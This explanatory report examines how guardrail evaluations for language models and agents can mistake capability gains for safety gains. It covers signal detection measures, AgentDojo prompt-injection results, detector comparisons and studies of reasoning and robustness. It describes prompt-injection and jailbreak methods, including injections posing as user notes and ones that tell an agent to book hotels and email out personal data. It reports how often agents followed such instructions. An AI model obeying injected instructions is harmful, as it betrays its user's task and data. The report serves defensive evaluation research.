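# Separating Safety Gains from Capability Gains in Guardrail Evaluations

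## What does a guardrail do, and how is its effect measured?

A guardrail is any component that developers add to an AI system to prevent harmful outputs or actions. The system is usually a large language model or an agent. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as an email account or a web browser. The underlying model is called the backbone. Guardrails defend against two main kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a product review, to divert the agent from its user's task.

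A release that adds a guardrail often changes other things too. It may include a stronger model, more reasoning, clearer instructions or extra training data, any of which could also make attacks fail more often. The usual safety scores do not show how much of the improvement came from the guardrail.

### Where guardrails act

Safety training comes before other guardrails and changes the backbone model itself. Developers train the model to give answers that human raters prefer, or they write attacks and train the model to handle them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the second method a "cat and mouse" game because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

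A safety prompt is an instruction that the operator writes and the model receives before every user request, with no change to the model itself. An example is an instruction to decline requests that could enable physical harm.

Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter, often a small classifier, checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks it if it looks like an attack. In an agent, the same filter can screen what the tools return, since injected instructions arrive that way. An output filter checks the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if the content is harmful. Monitoring models can also follow the backbone's written reasoning, its internal computations or the actions an agent proposes, and they can raise a flag, halt the system or call in a person. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defenses (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses "guardrail" only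 for external layers like these, but a wider sense that includes prompts and training is more convenient here because they raise the same measurement problem.

### Four measures

Suppose a company tests an email agent before and after adding an input filter, using 100 tasks with an attack hidden in the material and 200 tasks with no attack. These figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
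| **Attacked tasks** | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker's goal carried out | 40 | 10 |
| User's task completed, no harmful side effect | 45 | 60 |
| **Harmless tasks** | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly refused or blocked | 4 | 16 |
| Completed | 140 | 150 |

Here, the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the harmful result, falls from 40% to 10%. Utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still does the user's job safely, rises from 45% to 60%. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses or blocks, rises from 2% (4 of 200) to 8% (16 of 200). For a filter taken alone, this is usually called the false-alarm or false-positive rate. Benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed when no attack is present, rises from 70% to 75%. It is not simply 100% minus the over-refusal rate, because an agent can accept a task and then fail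 at it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines benign utility, utility under attack and targeted attack success rate for agents. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Code checks the outcome by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account. A chatbot's answer doesn't change any such records, so evaluators commonly use another language model to judge whether it was harmful.

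A guard's effect on attacks has to be read alongside its effect on the agent's ability to complete tasks. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked episodes and the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks. One guard cut attacker success to 4 of 64, but the agent completed only 13 of the harmless tasks. With another guard, attackers succeeded twice and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. A fixed set of text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked episodes, compared with 42 without a guard.

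### What a before-and-after difference measures

In the invented example, the filter wrongly blocked twelve more harmless tasks than before, but the agent completed ten more. A filter can stop a task but can't complete one that the agent would have failed. Among the tasks it didn't block, the agent's completion rate rose from 140 of 196 (71%) to 150 of 184 (82%). If that rise is more than chance, something besides the filter changed. Perhaps the company moved the agent to a newer backbone in the same release. In that case, the filter and the new backbone together produced the thirty-point fall in attack success, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

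The attribution problem is that a before-and-after difference measures the combined effect of everything that changed, not just the safety component. Clinical researchers call an additional treatment given alongside the one being studied a co-intervention.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes further training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and a test on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. After the training, attack success fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, while utility under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. These two scores are not enough to tell whether the training taught the model to disregard injected instructions, made it a better agent in general, or did some of each. Testing practice does not always require evaluators to separate such effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* counts both attacks on all the safeguards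 combined and attacks on individual components as evidence. A combined test may be enough to decide whether to release the whole system, but not to decide which part to keep.

A safety score can improve for three reasons. The system may have become better at discrimination, which means telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It may have become stricter and refuse more of everything. Or its general capability may have changed in either direction, since a more capable model may follow its safety instructions more reliably, but a less capable one may be unable to do what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and they suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked. A fall in attack success could therefore, in principle, result from a model becoming less capable.

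### Discrimination and strictness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments on uncertain evidence, gives a way to separate discrimination from strictness. Imagine that a filter assigns each request a suspicion score. Harmless requests form a bell curve of scores and attacks form another, further to the right, and the two overlap. The filter blocks everything above a threshold. Moving the threshold to the left blocks more attacks and also more harmless requests, while the curves stay exactly where they were. The discrimination index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

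d′ = z(block rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A companion measure, the criterion c, gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½ [z(block rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means a stricter filter. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so analysts often add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, a correction described in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

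Three invented filters show what the index does:

| Filter | Attacks blocked | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| B | 90% | 11.4% | 2.49 | −0.04 |
| C | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

For filter A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64, and the difference is 2.49 after rounding. For filter B, the values are 1.28 and −1.20, and the difference is the same, so B is A with the threshold moved. B lets through half as many attacks but raises more than twice as many false alarms, and the owner of filter A could make the same change at any time. A report that gave only the attack figures would make B look like a clear advance. Filter C blocks as many attacks as B without the extra false alarms, so it is better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

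Safety prompts seem to work largely by moving the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness. The family of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in the threshold, c, and 8% of the variation in discriminability, d′, after setting aside what the other factors explained. All 13 models were stricter under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44, and then adding a default for doubtful cases lowered it to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35, 2.41).

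By contrast, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′. That figure needs some caution because the three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others answered 850, and d′ depends on how hard the requests are. Still, if a release pairs a new safety prompt with a new backbone and d′ goes up, the backbone is the more likely cause.

Changing the backbone does not always improve discrimination, though. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same two formulas to agents that should sometimes decline to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model had a stronger bias toward acting but was no better at telling when it should. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, and c also rose. Abstention rates alone would not have distinguished these two cases.

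### Comparing filters at equal false-alarm rates

A block rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and evaluators should compare filters at the same false-alarm rate. Comparing d′ values instead would require assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example with unequal widths, in which an observer whose true sensitivity is 1.18 gets a d′ of 1.33 when reluctant to report a signal and 0.67 when quick to report one. The paper's data come from people looking for faint images on a screen, and filters may behave differently. But if attacks do vary more than harmless requests, a filter that seldom blocks will get a higher d′ than the same filter on a strict setting.

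The false-alarm rate also has to be low, because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. If a thousand out of a million requests are attacks, a 3% false-alarm rate blocks about 30,000 harmless requests. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's PromptGuard, at its default threshold, caught 22.8% of attacks with a 2.9% false-alarm rate, and suggests that no provider would accept blocking that much harmless use.

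*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen injection detectors after setting each one's threshold to give 1% false alarms. At those thresholds, the detectors caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of one set of AgentDojo attacks. PIGuard caught 2.1%. At its default threshold, it had flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks, since a single flagged output stops a task. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, PIGuard caught 95.1% at 1% false alarms, but its training data had included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used for scoring, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it is.

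Two guardrails with the same false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless text may have different rates on another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests a language model as an injection detector under four wordings of its instructions. With one wording, the model caught 11% of injections with 1.4% false alarms, and with another it caught 93% with 18.9%. By the formula, d′ rises from about 1.0 to 2.4, which suggests that the second wording makes the model better at telling injections from harmless text. But with that wording the model also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, almost the rate at which it flagged attacks.

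Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had the same difficulty with seven safeguards around one model. They set every safeguard that had an adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the 1% rate did not hold on other harmless text. False refusals also accumulate when safeguards are combined. The safeguards' separate rates implied a false refusal rate of 60% for the whole stack, but the measured rate was 83%.

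### Error in the measures themselves

All these rates come from samples, which are often small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common jailbreak collections hold 100 to 500 prompts and that some studies use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, so a guardrail that appears to reduce attack success from 55% to 48% may have had no effect. In *CT0*'s test, each harmless task accounts for three percentage points.

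Technical settings also add measurement error. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one model and varied only details such as the formatting template and the numerical precision. Attack success ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, with no guardrail added, lowered attack success from 77% to 47%.

Automated judges also introduce error. Across more than five million answers, Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used judges differed by up to 25% on the success of particular attacks and by up to 24% across models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that, on average, they perform only slightly better than chance. Another automated judge had already counted every answer in that collection as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the cases are harder than average, but such cases also determine a reported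 attack success rate. Judge errors may not cancel out in a comparison, because a guardrail can change the style of a model's answers and therefore the mistakes the judge makes. Beyer and colleagues recommend that developers of a new defense check about 100 judgments by hand and always report safety and over-refusal together.

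## How can a defense raise safety and every other score at once?

A guardrail that only stops attacks should lower attack success and raise utility under attack, since an agent that ignores an injected instruction can usually still finish the user's job. Benign utility should stay the same or drop a little. If benign utility rises too, some part of the defense is helping the agent with ordinary work, and that part may also be making the attacks fail. The help can come from clearer instructions, a more capable model, more training data, information the undefended system lacked, or more computation.

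### Clearer task instructions

As an agent works through a task, each tool call adds text between the user's request and the agent's next decision. One simple defense, known as "repeat prompt" or prompt sandwiching, restates the request after each call. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, one of the most capable models of 2024. Their attack used a message disguised as a note from the user, asking the agent to do the attacker's task first.

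| | No defense | Request repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| Utility under attack | 50.1% | 67.3% |
| Attack success | 47.7% | 27.8% |

Several of the defenses tested raised benign utility, "presumably because they put more emphasis on the original instructions". If so, the undefended agent sometimes lost track of its task even without an attack, and the added emphasis helped. This explanation was not tested.

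The published margin of error on the 85.5% is ±2.8 points, which assumes 629 independent cases. But benign utility depends on only 97 distinct user tasks, which would give a margin of about ±7 points. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) recomputed the scores from the published logs in November 2026, using 76 of the tasks and intervals that treat each task as one unit. Attack success was clearly lower with the repeated request (25.4%, 95% interval 18.9% to 31.4%) than without it (45.7%, 37.6% to 53.2%). Benign utility was 82.9% (73.7% to 90.8%) with the repeated request and 67.1% (56.6% to 77.6%) without it, but those intervals overlap.

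The overlap does not rule out a statistically significant difference, because the agent attempted the same 76 tasks both times. The percentages correspond to 63 completed tasks with the reminder and 51 without it. This net gain of twelve would be significant at the 5% level unless the agent failed ten or more tasks with the reminder that it had completed without it. A task-by-task count would show how many such tasks there were.

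Rescoring old logs can't show whether the gain would recur in new runs, and in one set of new runs it almost disappeared. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of GPT-4o on a larger set of AgentDojo attacks. The undefended agent already completed 81.4% of the harmless tasks, which left little room for improvement, and repeating the request raised that to 82.5%, a difference of one task. It is unclear why the undefended agent did so much better than in 2024. Under the same kind of attack, repeating the request still cut attack success by about half, from 42.2% to 21.8%, and raised utility under attack from 46.7% to 68.3%. Its effect on attacks therefore doesn't seem to depend on making the agent better at ordinary tasks.

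Wang and colleagues still rate the reminder as poor security. It let about a fifth of these attacks through, while their own filter let through at most 1.2% of any of the four fixed attacks they tried on AgentDojo. They also report results for an attacker who knows the defense and has a language model rewrite the injection until it works. That attacker succeeded 95% of the time against the reminder, 83% against the filter and 100% with no defense. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected something like this, since an injection can include an instruction to ignore any instructions that come later.

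Repeating the request puts more emphasis on the user's task and also places trusted text after the untrusted text. An evaluator could separate these two effects by repeating the request just before each tool output instead, which would keep the emphasis about the same but put the injection last again. If benign utility rose as before but attacks kept succeeding, the evaluator could attribute the original defense's protection to the reminder's position.

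When a defense is combined with a reminder that repeats the request, a different comparison is needed to separate their effects. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one on AgentDojo that runs the undefended agent and each of three defenses with and without the reminder, five times per condition.

### A stronger model in the loop

A defended system can include a stronger model, either as the backbone or inside the guardrail. Shavit ran a small pilot with a newer backbone, GPT-5.2, and no defense, on ten AgentDojo tasks with two injections each. The attack was the same one that had worked on GPT-4o in nearly half of cases. The agent followed none of the 20 injections, although the injected text reached it every time. This result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%. Still, a developer who added a guardrail while moving from GPT-4o to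 GPT-5.2 would have seen a large fall in attack success even if the guardrail did nothing. Testing the new backbone without the guardrail would reveal this. Shavit ran that test first, found no successful attacks for a defense to prevent, and did not test the defended version.

Changing the backbone can also accidentally weaken the attack. One version of the AgentDojo attack addresses the model by name. When Debenedetti and colleagues had the message address GPT-4o as Claude, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% when the message named no model. An evaluator who upgrades the backbone but keeps the old attack text could therefore see attacks fail only because they use the wrong name.

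The effect of a stronger model is easier to isolate inside the guardrail, because the rest of the design can stay fixed. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a guardrail that asks a separate language model whether a tool's output contains an injection and, if so, deletes the injected text. The paper tests this guardrail on AgentDojo with three models in that role.

| Model inside the guardrail | False alarms | Missed injections | Utility under attack | Attack success |
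|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

The guardrail lowered utility under attack by 13 points when it used GPT-3.5, but raised it by 8 points when it used GPT-4.1. A reader who saw only the GPT-4.1 result might credit the deletion method with a gain that depends heavily on the model carrying it out.

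The rise in utility under attack doesn't mean the agent became better at its work. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this guardrail with GPT-4.1 and a slightly reworded prompt, benign utility fell from 81.4% to 72.2% because the guardrail sometimes deleted harmless text. A capability-matched control is a comparison system with the same extra resources but no safety component. Here, it would put GPT-4.1 in the same place but give it a task unrelated to security, such as tidying the format of each tool output. If attacks failed there too, having a second strong model handle the text would explain part of the protection.

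*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) argues that general capability is what makes text-screening guardrails effective. Its benchmark, BELLS, compares specialised guardrail products with general frontier models given only a short instruction to label each prompt harmful or benign. Half of the BELLS score is for detecting harmful prompts, both plain and disguised, and half is for avoiding false alarms, so a filter that never blocked anything would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.926. The best of the five ranked products, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, and Meta's Prompt Guard came last with 0.646. One product, LLM Guard, caught almost none of the plainly worded harmful questions.

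The result is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because NeMo differs from the GPT-4 screener in both model and prompt. NeMo also runs on a general model, but it uses the older GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. Testing NeMo's prompt on GPT-4 and the short instruction on GPT-3.5 would separate the two effects. GPT-4 also helped to label the test prompts, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage. Grok 2 (0.896) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.890) also scored above NeMo, but their margins of error overlap with NeMo's, which is wide.

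The benchmark's successor complicates the picture. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 screening systems from 17 developers and found that the ranking depends on the task:

- **Plainly harmful requests.** A specialised model of modest size, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% with no false alarms. The best general model caught 93.5%, which is not a significant difference.
- **Jailbreaks.** General models had a median false-alarm rate of 14.2%, against 50.4% for specialised detectors, which tended to flag harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. General models also had higher median detection on three of the four datasets.
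- **Prompt injections.** Two specialised detectors caught 92.1% and 95.6%, and no general model exceeded 69.2%. The general models' instructions asked about harm and did not mention injection, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Comparisons within a model family come closer to isolating capability, because the developer and general approach stay roughly the same. Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms on jailbreak tests but seldom caught more attacks. The discrimination index d′ measures how well a model tells attacks from harmless requests. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, false alarms fell from 25.6% to 14.4% while detection stayed at about 77%, so d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.8. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, but detection also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. Its d′ hardly changed (2.3 to 2.2), which suggests that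 the newer model mainly became more lenient. These d′ values are rough because the rates are averages over four datasets.

Capability is therefore one reason a defense works, and it seems to matter most when a request is disguised. For familiar kinds of harmful content, a much smaller model with specialised training can do as well.

### Extra training data

In the fine-tuning study mentioned earlier, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, training data may have improved safety and skill together. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a new mix of conversations, then trained a further version on pairs of better and worse answers. The results on the easiest AgentDojo tasks, with 95% intervals, were as follows.

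| | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.85% (20.61–29.70) | 4.24% (2.42–6.67) |
| After training on conversations | 31.82% (26.97–36.97) | 0.91% (0.30–2.42) |
| After adding answer pairs | 28.18% (23.33–33.33) | 0.00% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 330 attacked cases, with 14 successful attacks before training and 3 after the first stage. The intervals for attack success meet at 2.42%, while those for utility overlap by almost three points. The seven-point gain in utility would only just be significant at the 5% level if all 330 cases were independent, and they are not, because AgentDojo pairs each user task with several injections. The fall in attack success is better supported than the gain in utility, which could partly be chance.

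The training mix could explain both changes in more than one way. It contained about 151,000 examples, including 12,541 prompt injection attempts and 20,000 harmful or harmless requests with suitable answers. It also included more than 38,000 examples of assistants using tools, the skill AgentDojo tests. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the answers in 18,497 of them.

There is some reason to think the model did learn to resist injections. Before training, it completed only a quarter of the user's tasks under attack, so some attacks probably failed because the model couldn't do what the attacker asked. If training had only made it more skilled with tools, it should have become better at the attacker's tasks too, but attack success fell.

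A comparison with the untouched model can't show whether the gains come from practice in using tools or from the injection attempts and refusals. Mu and colleagues also trained a baseline on an equal number of generic instructions for other models in the study, but they do not report one for AgentDojo. That baseline would match the amount of training but not the practice in using tools. A better control would keep the tool-use examples and replace the injection attempts and refusals with the same amount of neutral text. A second version could keep the injection attempts and refusals and replace the tool-use examples. The 18,497 examples answered by GPT-4o would be hard to assign to either version, because they combine tool use with system prompts that the user may try to override.

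### Extra information and extra computation

A guardrail may also do well because it has information that a rival lacks. Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, a small language model that rewrites each tool output to remove injected instructions before the agent reads it. Its input also includes the user's request. In an early experiment, they trained a version without the request. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0% for every attack, because this version deleted every sentence that looked like an instruction. It would also have deleted harmless ones, such as the items on a to-do list in an email.

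When DataFilter could see the user's request, it let through up to 1.2% of the fixed attacks and kept benign utility at 79.4%, two points below the undefended agent. Seeing the request mainly improved utility, because the filter could keep instructions that belonged to the task. The right comparison here is the same filter with and without the request, though the paper gives no utility figure for the version without it. Comparing DataFilter with a detector that sees only the tool output would not show whether a difference came from the filter's design or from the extra information.

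Sometimes the information comes from the test itself. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model had the highest detection rate, about 97%, but another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. As a control, Waibl and colleagues had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, which kept the harmful requests but removed most of the style. The small model's rate dropped to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. The researchers concluded that a model can pick up traces of a related model's style.

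Extra computation can also raise safety and other scores together. Many guardrails add calls to a model, and extra reasoning may by itself make a model harder to attack. But when Mu and colleagues had their models check and edit their own answers against the system prompt, results improved on some benchmarks and not on others. A matching control would use the same number of calls and the same amount of text for a general review of the answer, with no mention of safety.

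### Safety gained through lost competence

A defense can also lower attack success by making the system less able to do anything. AgentDojo includes an injection detector, a small classifier from ProtectAI that stops the agent whenever it flags a tool output. In Shavit's recomputation, the detector cut attack success from 45.7% to 7.9% and benign utility from 67.1% to 42.1%.

Stopping the agent at random would provide some of that protection. The agent completed 32 harmless tasks with the detector and 51 without it, a loss of 37%. Stopping 37% of all runs at random would reduce attack success from 45.7% to about 29%. This rough estimate suggests that random stopping could account for nearly half of the fall. The rest shows that the detector does recognise attacks. Evaluators could easily run a random stopper to measure how much protection comes merely from stopping some runs.

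A defense can achieve low attack success without losing this much utility. In the same recomputation, the tool filter had an attack success rate of 6.5% and a benign utility of 69.7%. In this defense, a language model chooses the necessary tools before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an agent that only has to summarize emails never gets the tool for sending them. But results for the same defense can differ greatly between studies. *PromptArmor* reports 0.8% attack success for the tool filter but only 18.8% utility under attack, compared with 56.3% in the original AgentDojo results. A table without utility would make the filter look better in *PromptArmor*, where the agent could do much less.

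*AutoDojo* (2026) reports a more extreme case on another agent benchmark, AgentDyn. With ProtectAI's detector in place, agents built on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each completed 1.7% of harmless tasks, down from 46.7% and 36.7%. Fixed attacks still succeeded 8.2% and 6.4% of the time, more often than the agents completed harmless tasks.

A weak backbone can have the same effect without a guardrail. In the 2024 AgentDojo results, Cohere's Command R+ had an attack success rate of 0.95%, but it completed only 25.4% of the harmless tasks. Comparing models of similar ability is fairer. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o completed similar shares of the harmless tasks, 66.6% and 69.0%, but attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o. Lack of competence probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

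Evaluators can also look at what the agent tried to do. One AgentDojo injection tells the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. The full attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, but the agent often carried out one half of it. Shavit labelled individual tool calls in the GPT-4o logs and found at least one malicious call in 14.9% of the attacks the benchmark counts as failures. If a change to the backbone reduces completed attacks but not attempts, the agent has probably become less capable. If attempts fall while benign utility holds steady, the agent has become harder to divert.

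## Does extra reasoning alone make a model harder to attack?

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a request. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model write out more intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. Developers usually do this to get better results on hard tasks such as mathematics and coding. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's measured performance depends on how much inference-time compute it gets and how that compute is allocated.

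Many guardrails add reasoning as a side effect. A safety prompt that tells a model to consider whether a request is harmful also makes it write more before answering. Some monitoring models also write out an analysis. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes one that writes a case that a prompt is safe, then a case that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. This takes 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guardrail that gives its verdict immediately. If a guardrail that adds reasoning stops more attacks, the cause could be its safety instructions or the extra reasoning.

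### More reasoning and nothing else

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how extra reasoning alone affects a model's resistance to attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning done by o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They did not train the models against the attacks, and they gave them no special defensive prompt except in some tests with images.

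Most of the tests used artificial tasks with unambiguous rules. In one, the model received an arithmetic problem, a marked block of text and an instruction to ignore everything in the block. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In another test, the model answered questions using a web page that contained injected instructions, and attack success fell to zero in most settings.

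With the "seven times" goal, attack success rose and then fell as reasoning increased. Zaremba and colleagues think a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. Some injections fail against weak agents for a similar reason.

Extra reasoning had mixed results on harmful requests. When another language model rewrote each request up to 25 times, the attack succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. But the rewriting often removed the harmful purpose, so an informative answer might no longer have broken OpenAI's rules. The automated judge still compared the answer with the original request, so the lack of improvement may reflect the judging more than the model. On 60 requests that did break the rules, combined with 35 known jailbreaks, safety scores rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

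Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, in random order and without knowing the level. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
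| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The number of attempts doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest, with little difference among the middle three. The results for prompts found at other levels probably overstate the benefit. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked against more reasoning, and the highest only on prompts that had worked against less, so some of the fall from 36% to 19% could come from the prompts themselves. Testing the same prompts at all five levels would remove this problem.

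Zaremba and colleagues write that extra reasoning "broadly improves model performance". In their image tests, accuracy generally rose on both ordinary and manipulated pictures. Extra reasoning is therefore a bundled capability gain, an improvement in general performance that comes with a guardrail and affects the safety score.

The paper also gives a reason why reasoning helps only in some cases. To respond safely, a model must be able to tell instructions from data, a suitable rule must exist, and the model must know that rule and apply it to a case unlike those in its training. Extra reasoning helps only with applying the rule. It can't supply a missing rule or settle what a vague one means.

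### Reasoning with a rule to apply

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 smaller open models. They set limits on the amount of reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). They cut the reasoning off and asked for the answer if a model reached its limit, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

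With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, up from about 60%. The rate of refusing harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at around 70%.

The prompts in the injection test included a rule against following instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to this rule. They argue that more reasoning helps a model recognize and follow it. That is plausible, but the rule was present at every reasoning budget, so the test can't show how much reasoning would have helped without it.

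In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested three related models that answer questions about images, with and without a rule telling them not to let text in the picture influence their answers. The models had no, a little or a lot of training against manipulated images, so they began the experiment with low, medium and high robustness. Each model had to describe a picture with a hostile message written on it. An automated attacker then altered the picture in small steps to try to make the model repeat the message.

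The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen text. A higher loss means the attacker is further from success. With natural logarithms, the text is at least 2.7 times less likely for each additional point of loss.

| Prior robustness | 100 steps, no rule | 100 steps, with rule | 300 steps, no rule | 300 steps, with rule |
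|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Medium | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| High | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule made the least robust model easier to attack and the most robust model much harder. For the medium model, a small early benefit had almost disappeared by step 300. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gain for the most robust model is far larger than the variation between runs. An evaluator who tested the rule on only one of these models could have concluded that it was harmful, useless or excellent, depending on which model they chose. McDonald and colleagues argue that the results differ because a model can follow a rule about an attacked image only if its training has taught it to make sense of such images.

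These models didn't reason before answering. In both conditions, the researchers started each answer with a correct description of the picture. In a control experiment, they replaced the description with the same number of random tokens, and the rule raised the most robust model's loss only from 11.4 to 12.5 at 100 steps. With no opening text, the rule had little effect on any model. So neither the rule nor the additional text did much alone, and nearly all of the benefit came from combining the rule with an answer that followed it.

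A second experiment tested whether adding text of any kind makes a model harder to attack. The prompt asked for an object's shape, color or texture and told the model to trust an accompanying sentence over the picture. Repeating the sentence five times raised the number of steps the attacker needed against the most robust model from 13.8 to 61.1. Using random tokens instead raised it from 15.5 to 27.5. By this rough comparison, extra text alone could account for about a quarter of the gain. However, the random-token test covered only one question about one image, while the other figures are averages over twelve such cases. The sentence also contained the correct answer, so part of its benefit came from extra information.

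McDonald and colleagues then let the same three models write out their reasoning before classifying clean and attacked versions of 200 images.

| Prior robustness | Clean images, accuracy without and with reasoning | Attacked images, accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Medium | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| High | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

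The paper counts the improvement on attacked images as a gain in robustness for the medium and high models, and the attacks did cause fewer errors. But those two models improved by almost exactly as much on clean images. Reasoning seems to have made them better at classifying images in general, and their earlier training let them keep that improvement under attack. The least robust model lost about half of the improvement when attacked.

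### When others can see the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues judged attacks by the model's final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning itself contained the forbidden content, which matters when users can read the reasoning. Longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful by this standard. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to injections fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

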